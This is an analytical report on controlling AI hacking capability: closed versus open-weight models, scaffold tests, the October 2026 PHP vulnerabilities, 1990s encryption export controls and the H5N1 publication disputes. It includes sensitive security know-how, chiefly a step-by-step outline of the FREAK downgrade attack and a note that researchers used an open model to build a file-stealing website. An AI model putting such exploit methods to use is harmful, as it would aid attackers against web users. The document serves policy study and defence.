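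The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable model, which means training it on Fable's best answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of its models' answers would contain little of that skill. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight ones. But the explanation is a guess that relies on an allegation, and it doesn't fit GLM-5.2 well, since CAISI found that model closer to the leaders at hacking than it was overall.

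Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their best hacking models.

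Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview. If he is right, and Z.ai kept to its schedule, Mythos Preview's head start lasted a little under five months, which is within the range AISI had measured. Open-weight developers would also have repeated the April jump. In June, Figueiredo had quoted an AISI official, Andrew Strait, as saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind.

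Lambert, though, was making an overall judgement, not reporting a head-to-head test like the one for Kimi K3. Axios' headline describes GLM-5.3 only as "nearly as good".

### AISLE's tests of small models

AISLE's founding argument is that the system around a model matters more for security work than the model does. If so, withholding Mythos Preview would achieve little. Fort tested this in April by isolating the code relevant to vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, then giving that code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

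All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that had featured most prominently in Anthropic's announcement. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The models differed sharply on the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the full problem, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. Rankings changed from task to task. On a simple exercise with harmless code that looks dangerous, several small models did better than much larger ones.

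Fort calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier". He argues that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

The obvious objection to Fort's tests is that he had already located the code to examine. In an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter contrasted finding a needle in a haystack with telling a needle from a single straw. A large program may have hundreds of thousands of files, and Mythos Preview had to work out which ones to examine. Fort says that his tests did not cover this search, and that they don't show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. He assumes that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search first.

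In a follow-up test prompted by a reader, Fort gave six of the models the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired version, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was correct in all six of its runs.

Suppose a program contains 10,000 functions, of which 10 have a serious flaw. A model that catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 10 real reports and 6,660 false ones, too many to check by hand. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false reports, which a small team could handle. The repaired function closely resembles the flawed one, so it was probably an unusually hard case, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be much lower than two-thirds.

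A scaffold can filter out some false alarms by running the program and checking whether the supposed flaw causes a fault. Fort thinks this is why the surrounding system is so important. But the check also depends on the model's skill. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false alarms partly to its ability to write exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The scaffold's filter may therefore work best with the models that developers restrict.

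AISLE has a strong record of finding vulnerabilities in whole programs. By April its system had found 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and more than 180 across over 30 projects. In a later article, AISLE cites a University of California, Berkeley, project that ranks it first in three of eight categories of AI vulnerability discovery.

This is good evidence that a scaffold and expert staff can make a big difference. It is weaker evidence about free scaffolds and small models, because AISLE's system is a commercial product that has run on many models, including Anthropic's. The company also profits if customers believe they don't need Mythos.

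### Scaffolds that search whole programs

Niels Provos, a security engineer, gives a better answer to the needle-in-a-haystack objection in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*. He describes a vulnerability-finding workflow built on IronCurtain, his open-source framework. The workflow reproduced some of the publicised findings and discovered new vulnerabilities in widely used software. He ran it with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

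The new discoveries matter most because nobody had pointed the workflow at the flawed code. They show that a public framework and an open-weight model can find unknown flaws in real programs. Comparing this setup with Mythos Preview would require more evidence, such as the number and seriousness of the flaws each finds on the same budget. GLM 5.1 is also much more capable than the smallest models in Fort's tests.

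Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compares how well AI systems find a common type of website flaw, in which the site fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. With only a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, at about $0.17 per flaw found, and Claude Code scored 32%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%.

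The difference of 14 to 22 points between GLM-5.2 and Semgrep's system looks like a large scaffold effect on a hacking-related task, but the two results may differ in model as well as scaffold. Semgrep also sells security software and chose the test. The test covers only the discovery of one kind of flaw, so it provides no evidence that GLM-5.2 could match a restricted model at exploit development, where the institutes found the largest gap.

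### The October 2026 disclosures

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released urgent fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. Under certain conditions, either flaw could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password. Governments including those of the United States and Japan told organisations to install the fixes or consider taking their sites down. Hundreds of sites went offline that day, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

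Other serious flaws became known in the same few days. One in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, received the maximum severity score and affected twelve years of releases (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists further problems in musl, a basic component of many Linux systems, and in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. Security workers began to call the month "Black October". In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

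The harm was smaller than the warnings suggested, at least at first. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 22 October that many organisations had reduced the risk in time and avoided massive real-world damage. Hackers tried to use the PHP flaws for more than a week before researchers at Perplexity, an AI company, confirmed a successful attack on a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract intruders (Jones, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, 27 October 2026).

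### What AI contributed

AI's part in the PHP discovery is fairly well documented, but it was less simple than headlines suggested. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a human developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while repairing something an outside audit had found. At the time, nobody could show how an attacker would use it. The security team disagreed about how to fix it, and the work stalled repeatedly.

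Earlier in 2026 the Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos. At the end of July the security company Calif began an audit under an OpenAI-backed programme, and on 11 August a Calif researcher reported that the 2024 problem could give an attacker control of a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it later that month. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, writes that researchers made the discovery "partly with an OpenAI model". AI therefore helped show that a neglected problem was an emergency, but people had found the first signs and took part throughout.

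Other claims about AI's role are inferences. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did, but it cannot know what every attacker had found. AI may be speeding up discovery, which would fit the sudden run of disclosures and the PHP Foundation's statement that its security team now receives far more reports than before. But the timing alone doesn't show that AI found the GitLab flaw or any other on Silcock's list. The PHP attack on the decoy also doesn't show that the attacker used AI, let alone an open-weight model.

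The dates are more useful for judging release controls. The PHP repair came 197 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and ten weeks after Calif and OpenAI sent their reports. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for well over a month. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the head start ended before defenders had repaired some of the most widely used software on the web.

More time would not have protected everyone, because the repair covered only versions of PHP that its developers still support. Greig cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive it. Secrecy also failed near the end, when Calif published a video of its demonstration by mistake and, according to the PHP Foundation, the software company Chainguard released the repair early. The early release gave attackers a chance to study the repair before most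 users could install it.

### Lambert's change of tone

Lambert has long defended open models. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called an open-weight model at the level of Mythos a more complicated case than earlier scares, but argued that open models were better at keeping up on benchmarks than at working reliably as agents. A few weeks before the October disclosures, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had got out in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden leap in risk.

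After the disclosures, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stands by the argument, but he is nervous about it and says he is not a security expert. He expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it maintains software, and he now doubts that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gives more credit to those who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe.

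Lambert considers a test in which Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. This is a much more direct sign of danger from an open-weight model than the PHP flaws, since the organisations credited with finding those worked with OpenAI or ran audits for defenders. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack.

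His argument from GLM-5.3 has a weakness that the October events don't resolve. By the time its weights came out, Glasswing members and others had spent more than four months finding and repairing flaws with the best closed models. A quiet September could mean that models like GLM-5.3 are less dangerous than people feared, or that the early repairs had prevented harm. In April, attackers with Mythos Preview's weights would have faced software that nobody had yet checked with that model. A month is also a short time to look for harm, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in until much later.

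## What did export controls on cryptography achieve before they were relaxed?

US export controls on cryptography probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary commercial software during the 1990s. They did much less to stop people who sought it out, because encryption code is short, easy to publish and easy to rewrite. Scaffolding code has the same properties, so this history is a good guide to what might happen if a government tried to restrict it, but a weaker guide to restricting model weights, which nobody can rewrite from a description.

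### Why encryption was on the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies, and intelligence agencies depend on reading what foreign governments and armies send. The United States therefore put most encryption products on its Munitions List, which also covers tanks, radar and body armour. Companies needed the State Department's permission to sell these products abroad.

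The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing, since anyone who wanted a licence had to explain the product in detail. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to intercept messages, but they were trying to gain time, as Anthropic was when it withheld Mythos Preview.

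Some customers could get strong encryption despite the controls. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length, because national security officials wanted to protect the world's financial system. The State Department also usually granted licences to foreign branches of American companies. These exceptions worked much like vetted access, but some cases fit them poorly. One multinational company had trouble getting strong encryption to an office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders later copied paper documents and computer files there.

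### Export versions

Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, a mass-market program could move to the Commerce Department's lighter controls if it used one of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. Public-key encryption, which programs use to agree on a secret key at the start of a conversation, was limited to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer to provide the same security, so the two limits are not comparable. The program also had to prevent users from changing the encryption. The National Research Council could not find any technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

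A company could still sell a stronger version at home, where the law set no limit. But American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions was expensive, so many sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser. The boxed one for American and Canadian shops had strong encryption, and the one on the internet, which foreigners could download, had weak encryption. Most Americans downloaded the weak version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace it with something stronger, but the committee expected many not to bother.

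The controls also discouraged uses of cryptography that the government did not want to restrict. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of a computer's users, had a minor feature that encrypted messages. Most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities, to avoid trouble.

### The arithmetic of key length

The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2^*n* possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the search. Trying every 56-bit key therefore takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

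In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French research institute, broke a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. Someone had posted the message, a fictitious customer's order to Netscape's online shop, as a challenge. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the key in 8 days, after trying slightly more than half the possibilities. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in 8 days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second.

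The US government's standard cipher, DES, used 56-bit keys. In 1993 Michael Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research, published a design for a machine that would cost less than $1 million and find a DES key about every three hours. Nobody was known to have built such a machine until July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Its custom chips tried about 90 billion keys a second.

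| Key length | Possible keys | Full search on the student's computer | Full search on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^20 years |

The table treats testing one key as the same amount of work for every cipher, which is only roughly true. On average, a search finds the key after testing half the possible keys.

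The 1998 machine cost about three times as much as the student's computer and was about 100,000 times faster, because its chips only tested DES keys. In 1996 the National Research Council had recommended allowing exports of DES, which it considered acceptably secure, but two years later a civil liberties group could break DES in days. A longer key solved the problem with almost no added burden on the user, so only the export rule kept exported software at 40 bits.

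### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. PGP used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys, far longer than the limit for exported software. The US government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for publishing it, then dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. By then PGP was on servers around the world, and a conviction would not have removed those copies, although it could have deterred other programmers.

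Philip Karn, an engineer at the communications company Qualcomm, tested the limits of the rules. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said the book was not subject to its controls. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and it ruled that the disk was a munition. In a letter rejecting his final appeal, the U.S. Department of State (1995) explained that it controlled the disk because the software could encrypt messages, not because of any information it contained.

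Karn sued over the distinction and timed how long it took to turn the printed code into a working program. In *Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, he told the court in December 1995 that he had photocopied the 18 pages of DES code, scanned them and corrected the scanner's mistakes, such as a zero read as the letter O. The compiler (which turns source code into a program a computer can run) flagged errors he had missed. His first test failed, and he spent about an hour finding a wrong number in one of the book's tables. He had working code after 3.5 hours. He estimated that a typist and a programmer could have done it without a scanner in under five hours.

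In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still upheld the distinction between the book and the disk. Judge Charles Richey reasoned that the government could rationally treat the disk differently because using the book took more time and effort. Karn had also argued that the same code was already available abroad. Richey refused to consider whether that made the control pointless, because he saw this as a foreign policy decision for the president.

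In 1997 PGP's publishers used the exception for printed books to get round the export controls. They exported the source code of a new version as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to release an international edition.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein had a more ambitious argument. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can work out the input. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote Snuffle to show that anyone could easily turn a hash function into an encryption program. Its source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until the user supplied one.

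The State Department told Bernstein that he would need a licence to export the code, an English explanation of it and his academic paper. After he sued, it said the paper was exempt. He argued that source code is speech and that a licensing system for it violated the First Amendment's protection of free expression. The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, agreed in rulings in 1996 and 1997.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the district court's decision by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules required them to get permission before publishing, let officials refuse whenever they thought national security required it, set no firm deadline for appeals and gave the courts no role. The majority decided only that this system was unconstitutional. It said that much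 software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. In his dissent, Judge T. G. Nelson compared source code to a tool, arguing that a few academics read it for its ideas but most people who receive encryption code just want to encrypt something.

This opinion has no authority as precedent, even in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, although people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. Judges can still consider its reasoning. On 30 September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed its rules first, and the case went back to Judge Patel. In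 2003 she ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules, meaning that he could not show they had harmed him in a way a court could remedy.

The stronger precedent is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export an electronic copy. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands. But it also said that national security can outweigh the protection. To justify a restriction, the government would have to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would directly reduce them. The court sent the case back for a decision under the new rules without saying whether the old ones had passed this test.

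A licensing rule for scaffolds might struggle to survive a free-speech challenge. If a coding agent can write a working scaffold overnight, the government would have difficulty showing that restricting published ones directly reduces any harm. Whether model weights are speech at all is a separate question.

### The rules of 1996 and 2000

None of the three cases ended with a final judgment against the controls. The executive branch relaxed them, in stages.

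In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but the new rules withheld most of the advantages that exporters normally had under Commerce. The State Department could refuse a licence on very general grounds, while the Commerce Department normally had to give specific reasons and consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad. As the Ninth Circuit noted, the usual exceptions for software that was already public, or already available from foreign sources, did not apply to encryption. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it unless the person took steps to keep foreigners out.

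The Commerce Department let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted a plan to develop and sell products with key recovery, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Key recovery lets someone other than the user obtain the key, and the government hoped it would preserve access to encrypted messages after the key-length limits had gone. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a government advisory committee's warning that the policy was damaging trust in American products. Foreign customers were hearing, often from their own governments, that all American products had a back door for US intelligence.

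On 14 January 2000 the department dropped most of the remaining restrictions. It still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and required licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls. Anyone could now post public source code with little more than a notice to the government. Karn, in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, writes that he let the courts dismiss his lawsuit at that point because he had got practically everything he wanted.

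### How much strong encryption was available abroad

Critics of the controls had argued for years that foreign companies were already selling encryption that American companies could not export. By March 1996, an ongoing survey by Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. When Hoffman and colleagues updated the foreign part of the survey in 1999, they found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES.

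Some foreign companies used the controls as a selling point. The controls gave Brokat, a German company, a way into internet banking software, because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market for that software, and encryption accounted for no more than a tenth of its revenue.

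A count of products doesn't show how good they were, however, or how many people used them. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for foreign products and found basic mistakes. One British product accepted keys of a single character. A Danish one used DES but restricted the characters in the key so much that many users would have less than 40 bits of real protection. The surveyors themselves had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures they had collected. (The committee did not think American security products were any better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the quality comparable. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey.)

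More importantly, most of the foreign products were separate security programs. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency reported finding no general-purpose software with encryption, such as a word processor or a browser, from a company outside the United States. People use encryption far more when it is built into a program they already have, so the committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, even though hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download a strong program.

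It was less sure how much of the delay the controls had caused. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where the law did not limit it, so indifference to security must explain part of the low use abroad. The controls also did not affect every target, because major powers wrote their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice. Intelligence agencies would have benefited mostly from targets who used whatever encryption their software offered, and the public record does not show how much useful information the agencies got from them.

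### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption stayed in the software after the rules ended in 2000. Web servers had to communicate with both American and export browsers, so their developers had included an export mode. Many servers still supported it fifteen years later, when researchers found two ways to exploit it.

The FREAK attack, which became public in March 2015, needs an attacker who can alter messages between a browser and a website, for example on a shared wireless network. It works like this:

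1. The browser asks for a secure connection with ordinary strong encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for the export mode.
3. The server, if it still supports that mode, replies with a 512-bit public key.
4. The browser should reject the key, since it never asked for one that weak, but a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it.
5. The attacker works out the private key that matches the public one and can then read or change what the user sends.

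In the 1990s, the last step would have needed exceptional resources. By 2015, it took several hours on about $100 worth of rented computers. Many servers also used the same key for long periods, so an attacker could do the work once and reuse the result.

Logjam, which researchers announced that May, did the same to another method of agreeing on keys, Diffie–Hellman. It exploited a weakness in the connection protocol itself, so even a browser without the FREAK bug could be vulnerable. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. Around 8% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

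The export rules were one cause of the flaws that put users at risk in 2015, because servers would not have had 512-bit export modes without the rules. Another cause was that software developers did not delete those modes in the fifteen years after they stopped serving any purpose. The United States had weakened the encryption to read foreigners' messages, but the flaws put users everywhere at risk, including Americans. The flaws do not show how often anyone was attacked.

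### Scaffolds and encryption code

Scaffolding code is at least as hard to contain as encryption code was. Karn needed an afternoon and some skill to turn 18 printed pages into working code, while a coding agent can write a scaffold from a description in plain English.

The export rules also show how far a ban on sharing scaffolds might spread. The State Department and the National Security Agency claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket", a connection where the user could add some. A scaffold has the same kind of connection for a model, so a similar rule for AI would cover nearly every program that can send text to a model and run what comes back.

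People may also adopt a good scaffold faster than they adopted good encryption. Users can't easily tell whether an encryption program is secure, because weak encryption also produces gibberish. Customers therefore relied on well-known companies, most of them American, which made the controls more effective. Someone using a scaffold can see whether the agent finishes its task and switch to another scaffold if it doesn't.

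Export controls on cryptography were also useful even when they slowed only the average user, because intelligence agencies gained whenever a target did not bother to replace the weak encryption in an ordinary program. A control on hacking ability has to stop the few people determined to attack someone, and they will make the effort to find or build a better scaffold. A restriction on scaffolds would therefore probably cause less delay than export controls did in the 1990s.

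### Why weights are different

Like Snuffle, a scaffold does nothing until the user adds a missing part. Snuffle needed a hash function, and several were already public. A scaffold needs a model, and users can add only a model they can get, which favours controls on weights.

A programmer can write DES from a textbook description alone, but a competitor with a description of a leading model's design still has to assemble the data and pay for the training to reproduce its weights. Printing the weights would also be impractical. At four characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, the 27 billion weights of Qwen3.6-27B would fill 36 million pages, and Karn's scanner, at about a page a minute, would have needed nearly 70 years to read them.

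This advantage ends once the weights are public. Prosecuting the person responsible would not remove them from circulation, just as a prosecution over PGP would not have removed the software.

Foreign availability also applies to weights, but a foreign programmer could write DES independently in a few days, while Z.ai and Moonshot had to train their own models before they could offer an alternative to the restricted American ones. How much such alternatives weaken a control depends on how well the best of them perform the restricted task. The number of open-weight models is a poor measure of this, as were the 805 foreign products counted in the encryption surveys. The UK and US institutes' tests of Kimi K3 are therefore more informative than a list of releases.

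Encryption can hide a criminal's messages or lock a victim's files in a ransomware attack, but it is mainly used to keep intruders out, so weakening it exposed the people it was supposed to protect. By contrast, a model that finds and exploits software flaws directly helps attackers as well as defenders. Delaying its spread could therefore prevent more harm than delaying encryption did, provided that defenders who need the model can still use it.

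## What did the disputes over publishing dangerous virus research settle?

The disputes settled very little about publication. In the best-known case, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on bird flu, but it changed its mind three months later, and both papers appeared in full. The United States has since focused mostly on controlling which experiments the government pays for, how laboratories run them and who can buy synthetic DNA.

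For AI, this history suggests that what people need to use a method is easier to control than the method itself. A published experiment is roughly like a scaffold, while virus samples, trained staff and laboratories are more like weights and computing power. The comparison has limits because a scaffold needs no laboratory and runs as soon as someone connects it to a model.

### Two papers on H5N1

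Biologists had already argued over a few such papers. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone might try the same with smallpox. In 2005, American scientists published their reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel the US government had just set up, reviewed that work and supported publication.

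The 2011 dispute was about H5N1, a bird flu. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who caught it. It did not spread from person to person, but scientists worried that it might evolve to do so. Two groups used US government money to study whether this could happen. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how influenza might spread in people.

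Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the advisory board to review both, although the board had no power to stop publication. In December it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the possible benefits, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of dangerous changes in wild birds, did not justify the risk of misuse. It also worried about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

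In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted for full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

A third of the members who voted still opposed printing Fouchier's paper in full, so the vote did not mean that the board had come to see the details as harmless. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) attributes the reversal partly to new information about the research and partly to the government's inability to make anyone withhold the details.

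### The plan for approved readers

In December the board had also wanted a way to give the missing details to researchers with a legitimate need. Nobody managed to build one, and US law made it difficult. Under President Reagan's 1985 directive, classification is the government's normal way to restrict basic research it has funded, and these papers were not classified. If the government had kept the full versions, it might have had to release them to anyone who filed a freedom of information request. The withheld details could also have come under export controls, so an American might have needed a licence to send them to a colleague abroad.

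Limiting sensitive details to selected readers also raised practical problems. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that nobody could say who would hold the data, who would choose the readers or by what criteria. He also could not see how details sent to a university or a public health laboratory would stay confidential. In 2012 *Nature* adopted a general policy against removing key findings from papers or sending those findings only to selected readers. In 2015 and 2016 it sought a technical assessment of six papers that raised similar concerns and rejected none of them because of the risk.

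The US government did not use redaction either. A policy it issued in March 2012 let agencies ask researchers to voluntarily leave out details, but by 2017 no agency had reported making such a request. In April 2012 the government also removed reviewing specific experiments from the advisory board's duties.

Vetted access to an AI model avoids the worst of these problems. A scientist who has read the missing part of a paper can pass it on. The companies in Project Glasswing received only Claude Mythos Preview's answers, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. If Anthropic had given each company a copy of the weights, it would have faced the same questions as Campbell.

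### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also wanted to examine Fouchier's paper before it was published, and the only legal tool it could find was export control. European Union rules require a licence to export certain sensitive technology, including knowledge from applied research, but exempt basic research. The government treated sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export because the journal is American.

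Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without one. He then applied, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported. By then the US board had reversed its advice.

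Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence, partly because of the Netherlands' duty to stop the spread of biological weapons. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, saying the lower court should never have heard the case because Erasmus had already received the licence it wanted.

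The appeal court therefore left open whether Fouchier's work was basic research and whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the requirement still applied. A scientist who wanted to challenge it would have to sue before applying for a licence. It was also unclear what would happen if someone published in a Dutch journal, since doing so formally requires no export licence but makes the paper available worldwide within minutes.

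The American encryption lawsuits also ended without a final judgment on the controls themselves. In both disputes, the rules treated similar information differently depending on its form or route. Philip Karn could export a cipher in a book but not on a disk, and Fouchier needed permission to send material to Washington that he might have been free to print in Amsterdam.

### What each side argued

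People who wanted to withhold the details thought the few scientists and health officials who needed them could get them privately, so publishing them would add a large risk for little benefit. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan later suggested a milder policy, in which journals would temporarily slow access to dangerous information instead of keeping it secret permanently.

Opponents replied that science depends on other people checking the work. Campbell argued that removing methods would prevent proper peer review and further research, and that young scientists might avoid a field where they could not be sure of publishing. Secrecy might also fail, because researchers talk at conferences, as Fouchier did in Malta, and post drafts on public servers before any editor has seen them. Laboratories in other countries can also do similar experiments and publish them.

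Another argument for publishing is that a paper gives away less than it seems to, because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill. Biologists learn to notice contamination, or to tell a wrong idea from a badly run experiment, mostly by working beside people who already can. Someone without that training could follow the same instructions and fail for reasons that aren't in the paper.

Not everyone finds this reassuring. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama said in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research* that "it doesn't take a lot of capacity to do dangerous research on biology" compared with work on nuclear weapons. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies that few people become capable without ordinary university training, but he thought their number was probably growing.

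The need for skill is more reassuring about amateurs than about trained scientists. The advisory board had worried about rogue laboratory researchers as well as terrorists, and a rogue researcher already has much of the necessary skill. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either H5N1 paper since 2012, but biological attacks are so rare that this record can't show whether publication was safe.

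### From publication to funding

After 2012 the US government tried to identify dangerous experiments before anyone carried them out. Its rules cover gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this research is harmless, and the rules are meant to catch the small part that could make a virus or other agent much more dangerous.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
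|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Agencies review proposals that involve any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and any of seven kinds of experiment |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops paying for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals |
| 2017 | Review framework | The health department reviews the riskiest proposals before funding them, and ends its part of the pause |
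| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules replaces the earlier ones |
| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | President Trump suspends federal funding for the riskiest work and orders new rules |
| July 2026 | High-risk research policy | The government bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |

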